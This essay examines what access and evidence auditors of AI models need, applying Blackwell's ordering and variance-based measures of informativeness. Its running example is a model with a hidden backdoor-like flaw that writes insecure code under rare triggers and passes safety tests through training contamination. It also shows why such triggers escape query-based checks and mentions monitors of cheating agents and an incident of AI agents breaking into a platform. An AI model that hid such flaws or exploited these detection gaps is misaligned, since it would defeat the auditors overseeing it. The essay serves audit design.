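# Broad access or the most relevant features: what the evaluator of an AI model should see

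## The choice between more access and better-chosen evidence

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, to find out whether the system is safe, fair or otherwise as its developer describes it. A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, contains billions of numbers, accepts a practically endless variety of inputs and results from a long series of training decisions. Auditors must judge it from a small part of all this, and they and AI companies disagree about which part that should be.

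Auditors mostly ask for more access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that an auditor who can only send prompts and read replies will miss problems that access to the model's inner workings or training data would reveal. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asks every frontier AI company to host independent evaluators and let them examine its training, deployment and safeguard practices as well as its models. Several chief executives had already promised similar arrangements, which GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes as employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat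 Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's head had pledged.

Developers resist giving evaluators more access, citing trade secrets and privacy. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho call the result an unresolved tug-of-war. They grant that the companies have reason to worry, since even an outsider who can only query a model can sometimes extract its training data or use its answers to train a rival. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to competitors. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information labs guard can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. If so, developers may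 be least willing to share some of the most useful evidence.

These arguments are about how much evidence an auditor should see. People ask less often which evidence matters most. Suppose one auditor studies the same two hundred facts about a model that are collected for every model, and another studies ten facts that someone picked because they bear on this one. It isn't obvious which auditor will judge the model better.

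### Type, covariate and evaluation

This section uses three terms from *The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024), an economics paper about the evaluation of people such as patients and job applicants. The *type* is the true quantity the evaluator wants to know, such as how safe a model is. A *covariate*, or feature, is one observable fact about the model. The *evaluation* is the value the evaluator expects the type to have, given the covariates they see. Iakovlev and Liang write the type as a function of the covariates, y = f(x₁, …, xₙ), where each covariate is 0 or 1 and every combination is equally common. An evaluator who sees only some covariates averages f over all the combinations that match what they see. The evaluation therefore equals the type if they see every covariate, and the population average if they see none.

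As an AI example, suppose a language model may have a hidden flaw that makes it insert security holes into the code it writes in certain rare situations. The type is 1 if the model does not have the flaw and 0 if it does. The evaluation is then the probability the evaluator assigns to the model not having the flaw.

In an invented example, 50 of 100 such models are sound and 50 are flawed, so the evaluation starts at 0.5. All the sound models pass a standard safety test. So do 30 of the flawed ones, many of them because their training data contained the test questions along with safe answers. A failed test sends the evaluation to 0, and a pass raises it to 50/80, or 0.625. The evaluator then looks at a training record that shows whether the data contained the questions. The questions were in the data for 5 of the sound models and for 25 of the flawed models that passed. A pass with clean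 data now gives an evaluation of 45/50, or 0.9, while a pass with contaminated data gives 5/30, or about 0.17. The record changes how the evaluator interprets a result they already had. Any number of extra safety tests that exactly the same models pass would have left the evaluation at 0.625.

### Four kinds of access

An evaluator can draw covariates from several sources. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for rigorous outside audits of leading AI companies, tabulates four kinds of access. The right-hand column below adds one item from the imaginary case for each kind.

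| Access | What the evaluator sees | An item in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's outputs for whatever inputs the evaluator sends | The code the model writes in reply to one prompt |
| Grey-box | Also part of the inner workings, such as written reasoning, sampling probabilities or some activation patterns | The probability the model gave to an insecure command before it produced a safe one |
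| White-box | Also all activations, the weights and the architecture | A group of weights whose removal puts an end to the security holes |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documents, logs and records of the organisation | The record that shows whether the training data contained the test questions |

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that define the model. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes for a particular input. Sampling probabilities are the chances that the model will produce each possible next word.

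Grey-box access includes black-box access, and white-box access includes both. Outside-the-box access is separate, because someone can read every training record without running the model, or have the weights without knowing how they were produced. Comparing levels within the first three kinds is therefore much easier than comparing weights with documents.

The border between white-box and outside-the-box access is not quite settled. Casper and colleagues, who introduced the term "outside-the-box access", count fine-tuning (training the model further on examples of the auditor's choosing) as a white-box technique, whereas Brundage and colleagues' table puts custom fine-tuning outside the box. The same table also puts training data outside the box, but their glossary lists it under white-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes the training procedure and source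 code in white-box access, but usually not the training data. An auditor who reports having had "white-box access" therefore doesn't make clear whether they saw the record that matters most in the example above, and a list of the items they saw would be more useful than that label.

The access auditors get in practice depends a good deal on who they are. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) pairs a company's own teams with white-box access, trusted third-party auditors with grey-box access, and outside researchers and users with black-box access. Brundage and colleagues, however, report that at the end of 2025 most third-party evaluators could only query the model, and hardly any had seen model internals or training data.

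### Broad and targeted evaluators

The kind of access determines where covariates can come from, but not how many the evaluator sees or who or what picks them. Iakovlev and Liang compare two evaluators who differ in these respects. Both see a core of standard covariates. The *broad* evaluator also sees a large share of the remaining covariates, not selected for the case at hand, while the *targeted* evaluator sees a smaller share that suits the case. The broad evaluator might be an algorithm that reads the same entries from every patient's file, and the targeted evaluator might be a doctor who ends up asking one patient about sleep and another about money.

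In an AI audit, a broad evaluator runs the same thousand tests on each new model. A targeted evaluator notices that a model scored suspiciously well on one test and asks for the training record relevant to that score.

The original names can be confusing. Iakovlev and Liang call the broad evaluator the "black box evaluator" because they have in mind an opaque algorithm that takes in a great many inputs. But when auditors speak of "black-box access", they mean that the model being evaluated is opaque to them, and this is the narrowest kind of access.

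The two distinctions are also independent of each other. An auditor who can only send prompts is a broad evaluator if they send a million from a standard list, and an auditor with all the weights is a targeted one if they spend the week on a single suspicious layer. Iakovlev and Liang's other label, the "human evaluator", is no better suited to audits, because a team of people with a fixed checklist is broad and an AI agent that follows up leads is targeted.

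### Why the evaluator cannot have both

An evaluator who could see everything and had unlimited time to understand it would not have to choose between more access and better-chosen evidence. In actual audits, though, resource constraints are hard to set aside. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes its case for access by "putting resource constraints aside", arguing that stronger access brings the auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch.

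The most obvious limit is time. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators still get days rather than weeks. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Goyal and colleagues note that when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026, three researchers working for six days carried out the only outside investigation.

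Evaluators are also short of staff, computing power and money. Brundage and colleagues write that third-party assessors generally have a fraction of the developers' personnel, computing budget and specialised tools, and that developers sometimes set very low limits on how fast they can query. They estimate, very roughly, that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a more thorough one lasting months costs $1 million or more, and the deepest kind, with continuous access, could cost several million dollars a year.

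These limits would remain even if the companies gave evaluators full access. Brundage and colleagues list 37 sorts of material that an auditor might examine, from query interfaces and weights to board minutes and casual conversations with employees, and some of these are enormous. An embedded evaluator with an employee's access still has to choose what to look at. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists too few resources, along with too little access, as a reason the companies' promises could have little effect.

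In the meantime, developers limit access for several reasons, which Charnock and colleagues describe. An outsider can work out a model's size and parts of its architecture from the probabilities it returns. Fine-tuning rights and a view of the safety filters would show an evaluator how to get round the safeguards. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next, and supervising them takes up the developer's staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with most of these problems, for example interfaces that let an evaluator analyse the weights without being able to copy them. If they are right, some of the limits are temporary. Regulation has not yet settled what access evaluators should get. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access for outside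 evaluators but does not specify what that is.

The broad evaluator's set may also leave out the decisive fact, and more time or money for the same kind of work would not fix that. Iakovlev and Liang give an extreme example with 100 covariates, in which the type is c if the first two covariates match and −c if they differ. Every evaluator sees the first covariate. The evaluation stays at 0 until the evaluator sees the second, even if they have seen the other 98, and then it equals the true type.

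Real audits are rarely this stark, but similar facts exist, and many of them are not in the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, for instance on whether the company's monitoring covers everywhere it runs the model. An evaluator can't find that out by prompting the model, no matter how many prompts they use.

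Targeting is not necessarily the better policy, because the evaluator has to know which fact to ask for and often finds out only by looking around. Casper and colleagues argue for outside-the-box access partly because documents and internal test results help auditors design more targeted tests. In the example, the evaluator asks for the right training record only if they already suspect that the data contained the test questions. Wider access can therefore help evaluators find relevant evidence, though it can also take up their time.

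The theory for weighing more access against better-chosen evidence comes from statistics and economics. The original work does not apply it to AI audits, but some of it carries over easily. Vadlamani and colleagues already propose treating auditing as a statistical problem, in which the auditor estimates from incomplete and noisy observations how likely a system is to violate some requirement.

Other parts carry over less well. Iakovlev and Liang assume that both evaluators draw the correct conclusion, on average, from whatever they see. A hospital can come close to this because it has records of many past patients whose illness eventually became clear. AI evaluators have few frontier models to learn from, and people rarely know for certain whether a given model had a hidden flaw. Even the type can be vague. "Free of this flaw" is a definite property, but Vadlamani and colleagues observe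 that safety in general has no agreed definition for auditors to measure a system against.

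## How Blackwell's ordering compares evaluators

Suppose that a model either has the hidden flaw or does not, and that evaluators always draw the right conclusion from what they see. Blackwell's ordering defines when one evaluator's evidence is better than another's, whatever they need it for. The statistician David Blackwell worked it out in the early 1950s, and economists still use it as the standard way to compare sources of information.

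### Tests as tables of probabilities

An *information structure*, which Blackwell called an experiment, is a rule that gives the probability of each signal in each state of the world. In the example, the states are "flawed" and "sound", and the signals are the possible results of a test. If there are finitely many states and signals, the rule is a matrix with one row for each state and one column for each signal, and each row adds up to 1.

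Tests A and B each either flag a model or pass it. Whether or not the model is flawed, A is right 90% of the time and B is right 70% of the time. The tests can be written as the matrices A = (0.9, 0.1; 0.1, 0.9) and B = (0.7, 0.3; 0.3, 0.7), with semicolons separating the rows. The first row gives the probabilities of a flag and a pass for a flawed model, and the second row gives them for a model without flaws.

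*Garbling* a signal means adding noise to it or dropping detail from it without looking at the model again. Suppose someone runs test A but reports the opposite result a random quarter of the time. A flawed model then gets a flag with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7, and a sound model gets a pass with the same probability, exactly as in test B. In matrix form, B = AM, where M = (0.75, 0.25; 0.25, 0.75) gives the chance of each report for each original result. M must be the same for flawed and sound models, because the person garbling the result doesn't know which kind the model is.

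A garbling can also merge results. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online economics lecture, starts from a test with three results, which have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one state and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the other. If a coin toss turns each middle result into one of the outer two, the test becomes a yes-or-no test that is right 75% of the time. Nobody can recover the original test from this one, because the coin toss has mixed the unclear cases with the clear ones.

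### Blackwell's theorem

A decision problem consists of the possible actions and a payoff for each action in each state. For example, an auditor might have to approve a model or withhold approval, and lose a great deal by approving a flawed one. An expected-utility maximiser looks at the signal, updates their probabilities and takes the action with the highest average payoff.

According to Blackwell's theorem, the following two statements about information structures P and Q are equivalent:

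- Q is a garbling of P.
- Every expected-utility maximiser does at least as well with P as with Q, in every decision problem.

When they are true, P *dominates* Q, whatever the evaluator's starting beliefs. As QuantEcon notes, if P is at least as good as Q in every problem for someone who gives each state a nonzero probability, P is at least as good for everyone.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, showed that a garbling is never more useful than the original, but proved the converse only for two states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credited Sherman and Stein with proving the converse for finitely many outcomes and gave a new proof that works without that restriction.

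A garbling never helps, because anyone who sees the original result can garble it themselves. Suppose an auditor has a good rule for acting on test B. A colleague who sees only A's result can randomly flip it a quarter of the time, treat the outcome as a result of test B and follow the same rule. In each state, the colleague takes each action with the same probability as the auditor, so their average payoffs are equal. The colleague may do better still by acting on A's result directly.

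It is harder to prove the converse, that if P is at least as good as Q in every decision problem, then some matrix garbles P into Q. In *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, Börgers (2023) gives a short proof that uses a game. An opponent chooses a loss between 0 and 1 for each pair of state and Q-signal. A garbler chooses a matrix M that turns P's signals into imitation Q-signals. The opponent receives the average loss under the imitation minus the average loss under the real Q, with all states equally likely.

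Any choice of losses defines a decision problem. Since P is at least as good as Q in that problem, the garbler can find an M that keeps the opponent's payoff at zero or less. This M may depend on the losses, but the game is zero-sum and has an equilibrium, so there is a single matrix M₀ that keeps the payoff at zero or less whatever losses the opponent chooses. If the imitation PM₀ produced some signal more often than Q does in some state, the opponent could get a positive payoff by setting the loss to 1 for that signal and state and to 0 for all other combinations. So in every state, no signal is more likely under the imitation than under Q. The probabilities in each state add up to 1 in both cases, so they must all be equal, and Q = PM₀.

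The theorem is useful in practice because nobody can check every decision problem, whereas looking for a suitable matrix is a finite calculation.

### Tests that cannot be ranked

Blackwell's ordering cannot rank many pairs of tests, including C and D. Test C flags half of flawed models and no sound ones, so a flag from C proves that the model is flawed. Test D flags all flawed models and half of the sound ones, so a pass from D proves that the model is sound. The table assumes that half of all models are flawed. "Risk" is the probability that the model is flawed, which equals 1 minus the evaluation.

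| Test | Flawed models flagged | Sound models flagged | Chance of a flag | Risk after a flag | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 1/2 | 90% | 10% |
| B | 70% | 30% | 1/2 | 70% | 30% |
| C | 50% | 0% | 1/4 | 100% | 33% |
| D | 100% | 50% | 3/4 | 67% | 0% |

A regulator might get a payoff of 1 for approving a sound model, −9 for approving a flawed one, and 0 for withholding approval. They would then approve a model only if its risk of being flawed was below 10%. With test D, they approve the quarter of models that pass, all of which are sound, and their average payoff is 0.25. Test C is worthless to them because even a model that passes has a one-in-three risk of being flawed, so they would approve nothing.

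Now consider a company that recalls a model only if the risk of a flaw is above 90%. Its payoff is 1 for recalling a flawed model, −9 for recalling a sound one, and 0 for doing nothing. Test C gives an average payoff of 0.25, while test D gives 0 because the risk never rises above two in three. Neither test dominates the other.

The matrices also show that neither evaluator can imitate the other. D never passes a flawed model, but C passes some, so imitating D with C would require turning every C pass into a flag. Since C passes every sound model, the imitation would flag all of them, whereas D flags only half. A similar argument shows that D cannot imitate C.

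For two states and two yes-or-no tests, Blackwell found that one test dominates another if its two risk figures enclose the other's, with both pairs spread around the same average. A's 10% and 90% enclose B's 30% and 70%, so A dominates B. The ranges for C and D only overlap, so neither dominates the other. A dominates neither C nor D, even though it is right 90% of the time and they are right 75% of the time. A pass from A leaves the risk at exactly 10%, so the regulator gains nothing from it.

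This makes the order demanding, and it generally leaves signals unranked, as the 2022 lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* warn. Even when one source dominates, the order doesn't measure how much better it is (*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, 2025). But *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a study of AI-assisted decisions, calls a missing ranking the correct conclusion, because the value of a medical classification depends on how likely an illness must be before a doctor intervenes. This seems right for audits too, since deciding whether to release a model requires evidence that can clear it, while deciding whether to withdraw one requires evidence that can establish a flaw.

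### Ordering kinds of access

Blackwell's ordering applies to access as it does to tests. An evaluator who sees everything another sees and more can ignore the extra, and ignoring information is a garbling. White-box access therefore dominates grey-box access, which dominates black-box access.

Black-box access can literally be a garbling of grey-box access. A language model usually writes by computing a probability for each possible next word and drawing one at random. An evaluator who sees the probabilities can make the draw themselves, but cannot work out the probabilities from the drawn word alone.

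Blackwell's ordering generally doesn't rank white-box and outside-the-box access against each other. Suppose that a search of the weights finds the faulty mechanism in half of flawed models and never finds one in a sound model, which makes it equivalent to test C. Suppose also that the training records show that the developer trained every flawed model, and half of the sound ones, on insecure code, which makes the records equivalent to test D. The regulator would want the records, and the company considering a recall would want the weights. If the two sources are independent among flawed models and among sound ones, an evaluator with both can identify a quarter of all models as flawed and a quarter as sound. For the other half, the risk stays at 50%.

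Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, makes a similar point about AI evaluation in general. He represents each observer by grouping together the inputs that observer cannot tell apart. One observer is at least as sharp as another if they draw every distinction the other draws, and Mahran expects that most pairs of observers cannot be ranked this way. In his model, an added monitor improves a group only if it can distinguish two inputs that none of the others can, so several auditors who all miss the same distinctions are no sharper together than one of them alone.

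The same ordering applies to the broad and targeted evaluators from the previous section if the two hundred facts the broad evaluator sees include the ten picked for a particular model. The broad evaluator can then do anything the targeted one can. An ideal evaluator, who reads everything without effort and interprets it correctly, therefore never does worse with the larger set, but a real evaluator can, because they may give the ten facts too little attention among the two hundred.

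If the ten facts include one that the broad evaluator doesn't see, Blackwell's ordering generally doesn't rank the two sets. But one set can dominate another without containing it. In Iakovlev and Liang's example with 100 covariates, the first two determine the type, so an evaluator who sees only those two dominates one who sees every covariate except the second, at least for decisions that depend only on the type.

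### When the evaluator already has other evidence

Blackwell's order compares sources of evidence on their own, but an evaluator usually has some evidence already, and a dominated test can then be the more useful one to add. Suppose an auditor has a pass from test A, which leaves the risk at 10%, and A always gives the same result for the same model. Running A again adds nothing. But if the errors of B, the dominated test, are independent of A's, a pass from B lowers the risk to 1 in 22, or about 4.5%, and the regulator could now approve the model.

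The matrices for A and B cannot show this, because they describe each test separately without describing how their results are related. According to Cheng and Börgers (2024), in *Diversity, Disagreement, and Information Aggregation*, ranking two signals regardless of what else the decision-maker might know requires a much stronger condition than Blackwell's. *Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals* (2024) gives such a condition for signals that arrive over time. At each stage, every result of the better signal must either reveal the state or determine the other signal's result.

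A level of access that includes everything in another level always meets this condition. White-box access therefore ranks above black-box access whatever other evidence the two evaluators share. A claim that one test dominates another because it is more accurate is less robust.

### Trading queries against access

An evaluator with a weaker signal can often compensate by collecting more observations. To illustrate with tests A and B, assume that runs are independent given the state, unlike the repeated run of A just described.

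One run of A dominates two runs of B, because even two matching B results only move the risk to 84% or 16%, which is inside A's range. Three flags from B can raise the risk to 93%, which is outside that range, so one run of A doesn't dominate three runs of B. The three runs don't dominate A either, because their majority vote is right only 78% of the time. With four to eight runs of B, there is still no dominance in either direction. With nine, the majority is right 90.1% of the time, and adding a little noise to the vote reproduces test A exactly, so nine runs of B dominate one run of A.

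Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019) studied such comparisons for large numbers of runs in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*. They say P dominates Q *in large samples* if there is some n₀ such that, for every n ≥ n₀, n independent results from P dominate n from Q. This can be true even when one result from P doesn't dominate one from Q.

One of their examples in effect compares test A with an inspection that is inconclusive half of the time and otherwise always right. In a single run, neither is better for every purpose. If an auditor has to guess the state after one run, the guess is wrong 25% of the time with the inspection and 10% of the time with A. But the more often the auditor repeats the inspection, the less likely it is that every result is inconclusive. After eleven runs, the chance of a wrong guess is 0.024% with the inspection and 0.030%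 with A, and with enough runs the inspection is better for every purpose.

For two states, Mu and colleagues found a general way to tell which test wins. It uses *Rényi divergences*, a family of measures of how different a test's results look in the two states. If result s has probability p(s) in one state and q(s) in the other, the divergence of order t is

Rₜ = 1/(t − 1) × log Σ p(s)ᵗ q(s)¹⁻ᵗ,

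where the sum runs over all results. This covers every t above 0 except 1, where the average of log(p(s)/q(s)) in the first state takes its place. A high t gives more weight to results that are much likelier in one state than in the other. P dominates Q in large samples exactly when P has the higher divergence for every t, whichever state comes first in the formula. The result requires that Q's results never settle the state outright, and that the two tests don't tie in how strong their most extreme results are.

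Divergences suit this comparison because they add up. Ten independent runs have ten times the divergence of one, so the ranking doesn't depend on the number of runs. Divergences also show how many runs of B it takes to match one run of A. The ratio of A's divergence to B's is lowest for very high t, at about 2.6, and highest at t = 1/2, at about 5.9. In large samples, a run of A is therefore worth at least 2.6 runs of B for any purpose, and 5.9 runs of B are enough to replace a run of A for any purpose. If there are between 2.6 and 5.9 runs of B for each run of A, the better choice depends on the decision.

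The exchange rate is less reliable for a short audit. Mu and colleagues describe a pair of tests in which two runs of one dominate two runs of the other, but three runs don't dominate three. They also give a formula for a sufficient number of runs, but say that it is far from tight. They show that independent evidence can work like extra runs. If P has the higher divergences, there is always some independent source such that P combined with it dominates Q combined with it.

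In an audit, the runs are queries, and deeper access makes each query more informative. Suppose that in some situation a model writes an insecure command once in every 1,000 replies. An evaluator who can look up the command's probability needs one query, while an evaluator who sees only the replies needs about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the command even once. Extra queries can make up for shallower access here, but many are needed. Goyal and colleagues have measured similar trade-offs in experiments.

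C and D cannot be ranked however often they are repeated, because no number of passes from C brings the risk to exactly zero and no number of flags from D brings it to exactly 100%. But repetition makes the difference between them matter less. Four independent passes from C lower the risk to 1 in 17, or about 6%, which is low enough for the regulator for whom a single pass was useless.

The theory is also less tidy when there are more than two states, as there will be if a model can fail in several ways. Mu and colleagues conjectured which conditions would then be enough for dominance in large samples, and Farooq, Fritz and colleagues (2023), in *Matrix majorization in large samples*, proved a slightly different version. Liu (2026), in *Blackwell Boundaries*, then disproved the original with an example that has a natural reading in terms of AI monitoring. An agent is either honest or cheating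 in one of two ways, all equally likely, and a monitor gives one of two signals:

| Chance of the first signal | Honest | First way of cheating | Second way of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor P | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Monitor Q | 50% | 40% | 73% |

P is much better than Q at telling the two ways of cheating apart. But a single signal from P leaves the chance that the agent is honest unchanged at one in three, while a signal from Q moves it slightly, to 31% or 37%. An evaluator who gains 2 by leaving an honest agent alone and 1 by restricting a cheating one averages 0.667 with P and 0.711 with Q. Liu proved that P doesn't dominate Q at any number of runs, although P meets all the conjecture's conditions. The result of Farooq and colleagues still holds because it also requires P to be strictly ahead in certain limiting cases, and P and Q tie in one of these.

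All these exchange rates depend on each query adding independent information, and queries to a real model often don't, as with the contaminated safety test in the previous section.

Rare flaws are also hard to find by querying. If w of N possible inputs trigger a flaw, *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) gives the chance that q different random queries miss all of them as (N − w choose q) divided by (N choose q). With a million possible inputs and ten that trigger the flaw, 10,000 queries miss all ten about 90% of the time. To be certain that no input triggers the flaw, an evaluator who can only query the model has to try all million, because any untested input could trigger it. If a training record narrowed the possible triggers to 1,000 inputs, the evaluator would need to try only those.

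## Accuracy as the spread of the evaluator's verdicts

The more an evaluator learns, the more widely its verdicts spread around the population average. The spread is zero for an evaluator who sees nothing and equals the full spread of the types for one who sees everything. We can therefore compare evaluators by the spread of their verdicts as well as by the probability table of each test.

### Why better information spreads evaluations out

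In the earlier example, 80 of 100 models pass a contaminated safety test and each get an evaluation of 0.625. With the training record, the evaluator gives 50 of them 0.9 and the other 30 about 0.17. Some evaluations rise and others fall, but the average is still (45 + 5)/80 = 0.625.

The same is true whenever an evaluator sees additional covariates. Let y be the type, S a set of covariates and T a larger set that contains S, and write ŷ(S) and ŷ(T) for the evaluations based on each. According to the law of iterated expectations, averaging in two steps gives the same result as averaging in one, so

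E[ŷ(T) | S] = ŷ(S).

Among models that look the same to an evaluator who sees only S, the evaluations based on T average to the evaluation based on S. An evaluation based on T is therefore the one based on S plus a revision that averages zero. Evaluators cannot predict the direction of this revision, because if they could, they would already have adjusted the evaluation based on S.

Now take any convex function g, meaning a curve that bends upwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of g over several values is at least g of their average. Within each group of lookalike models, g(ŷ(S)) is therefore at most E[g(ŷ(T)) | S], and averaging over the groups gives

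E[g(ŷ(S))] ≤ E[g(ŷ(T))].

If g is the squared distance from the population average, this means the variance of the evaluations never falls when the evaluator sees more. A developer whose payoff is a convex function of the evaluation gains on average from a better-informed evaluator, and one with a concave payoff loses. The argument also covers garblings, since a garbled signal adds nothing to what the original reveals about the model. *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (2026) uses this form of the argument for two states.

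The spread of the evaluations also measures their accuracy. Split the type into the evaluation and the error, y = ŷ + (y − ŷ). Among models with the same evaluation the errors average zero, so the errors are uncorrelated with the evaluations and the two variances add up to the variance of the type. The variance of the error is the expected squared error, which gives

E[(y − ŷ)²] = Var(y) − Var(ŷ).

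The variance of the type doesn't depend on the evaluator, so any increase in the variance of the evaluations reduces the expected squared error by the same amount. In the example, the type has a variance of 0.25. The evaluations have a variance of 0.0625 when the evaluator sees only the safety test and 0.163 when it also sees the record, so the expected squared error falls from 0.19 to 0.09. Iakovlev and Liang use the negative of the squared error as the payoff of a person who wants an accurate evaluation.

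### Mean-preserving spreads

Two sets of evaluations can have the same variance and still differ in ways that matter for decisions. A stricter comparison uses all convex functions instead of just the square. One distribution is a *mean-preserving spread* of another if both have the same average and every convex function has at least as high an expected value under the first. The economists Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz used this in 1970 to define when one gamble is riskier than another. Investors generally dislike spread in their returns, but in an evaluator's verdicts it is a sign of knowledge, provided the verdicts are right on average.

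Nobody can check every convex function, but there is a simpler test. Let F(t) be the share of evaluations at or below t, and let S(t) be the area under F from 0 to t. This area equals the average amount by which evaluations fall short of t, counting zero for those above it. If two distributions have the same average, the first is a mean-preserving spread of the second exactly when its S(t) is at least as high at every t. QuantEcon explains that this works because any convex function can be built from a straight line and a mixture of "hinges", which are flat on one side of a threshold and rise steadily on the other. The straight line has the same average value under both distributions because their averages are equal.

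The table applies this check to tests A to D from the previous section, with half of all models flawed. Test A gives evaluations of 0.1 or 0.9, and test B gives 0.3 or 0.7. Test C gives 0 for a quarter of models and 2/3 for the rest, and test D gives 1 for a quarter and 1/3 for the rest. S(t) is linear between the thresholds shown, so no others need checking.

| Threshold t | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
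| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.075 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.117 | 0.017 | 0.083 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2/3 | 0.283 | 0.183 | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| 0.7 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.275 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

A's figure is never below B's, so A's evaluations are a mean-preserving spread of B's. C and D both have a variance of 1/12 and an expected squared error of 1/6, but C's figure is higher at thresholds below 1/2 and D's is higher at thresholds above it, so neither is a mean-preserving spread of the other.

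The payoffs from the previous section follow from the same table. The company considering a recall earns ten times the figure in the first row. The regulator earns ten times the amount by which the figure in the row for 0.9 exceeds 0.4, because 0.4 is the figure for an evaluator with no information. A is worthless to this regulator even though it has almost twice the variance of D.

The ranking can also depend on the threshold when the verdicts of both sources are spread symmetrically around their average. In a medical example from *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, one classifier gives a 0% or 100% chance of cancer in a third of cases and 50% in the rest, while another gives either 21% or 79%. Both have a variance of 1/12. The first is more useful to a doctor who intervenes when the chance of cancer is above 25%, and the second to one who intervenes when it is above 50%.

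### Types with more than two values

When the type is either 0 or 1, the evaluation is the probability that the type is 1, so it fully describes the evaluator's belief about the type. In this case, one source dominates another in Blackwell's sense exactly when its evaluations are a mean-preserving spread of the other's.

With more than two possible values, an evaluator's belief is a list of probabilities, which the evaluation reduces to an average. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* explains that Blackwell's order still corresponds to a mean-preserving spread of the full lists. A spread of the averages is a weaker condition, which Ganuza and Penalva (2010) call *integral precision* in *Signal Orderings Based on Dispersion and the Supply of Private Information*. They study a seller who decides how much bidders learn before an auction. Because bidders have different tastes, more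 information raises some bidders' estimates of the object's worth to them and lowers others'.

Suppose that a third of models are dangerous (type 0), a third are repairable (type 0.5) and a third are sound (type 1). A "repairability check" shows only whether a model is repairable. The evaluation is 0.5 either way, because the dangerous and sound models also average 0.5. A "soundness check" shows only whether a model is sound, and the evaluation is 1 if it is and 0.25 if it isn't. By integral precision, the soundness check is clearly better. But the repairability check is better for an auditor who selects models for repair, gaining 1 for each repairable model and losing 1 for any other. They get an average of 1/3 per model with the repairability check and 0 with the soundness check, since a model that isn't sound is as likely to be dangerous as repairable.

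Integral precision is enough if the payoff from every action is linear in the type, because then only the average type matters. It is also enough for comparing squared errors. The auditor in the example needs a stronger condition because repair helps only the models in the middle, so its payoff is not linear.

Stronger measures of dispersion have the opposite problem, since an evaluator can gain information without the evaluations satisfying them. Ganuza and Penalva's *supermodular precision* requires the gap between any two percentiles of the evaluations to stay the same or widen. In the contaminated-test example, adding the training record shrinks the gap between the 10th and 40th percentiles from 0.625 to 0.17, although the evaluator has only learned more. Ganuza and Penalva show in a working paper, *On Information and Competition in Private Value Auctions* (2006), that the usual criteria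 of informativeness imply only the weakest of their precision criteria.

### Relevance

The *relevance* of a set of covariates is the share of the type's variance that they explain, Var(ŷ)/Var(y). It ranges from 0, when the covariates give no information about the type, to 1, when they determine it. Test A has a relevance of 64%, B 16%, and C and D 33% each.

Relevance is a property of sets of covariates, and adding up the relevance of single covariates can be badly misleading. In the earlier example where the type depends only on whether the first two covariates match, neither explains anything by itself, but together they explain the type completely, so someone who ranked the covariates one by one would discard both.

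The contaminated safety test is a milder case. If the test questions were not in the training data of the 20 models that failed, the test alone explains 25% of the variance and the record alone explains 19%, but together they explain 65%. In Iakovlev and Liang's medical example, a doctor may interpret a patient's dizziness and electrolyte imbalance differently after learning that the patient is fasting.

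This can happen even when the covariates simply add up. Suppose a safety score is the sum of a model's true safety and the inflation from memorised questions, and that these two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The score alone explains half of the variance in true safety. The inflation alone explains none of it, because the two are unrelated, but an evaluator who knows both the score and the inflation can subtract the inflation from the score to get the model's exact true safety.

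Covariates can also overlap, as when exactly the same models pass several safety tests. An evaluator looking for the best ten covariates out of two hundred would therefore have to compare sets of ten, and there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ of these.

Relevance ranks sources completely when the type is a single number and beliefs follow normal distributions. *Redundancy and synergy in multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell order* (2026) shows that, under normal distributions, one source dominates another exactly when it leaves no more posterior covariance. For a single number, this covariance is the variance that remains after the evaluator has seen the evidence, so the source with the higher relevance is better for every decision. Higher relevance doesn't guarantee this for a yes-or-no type, as tests C and D illustrate.

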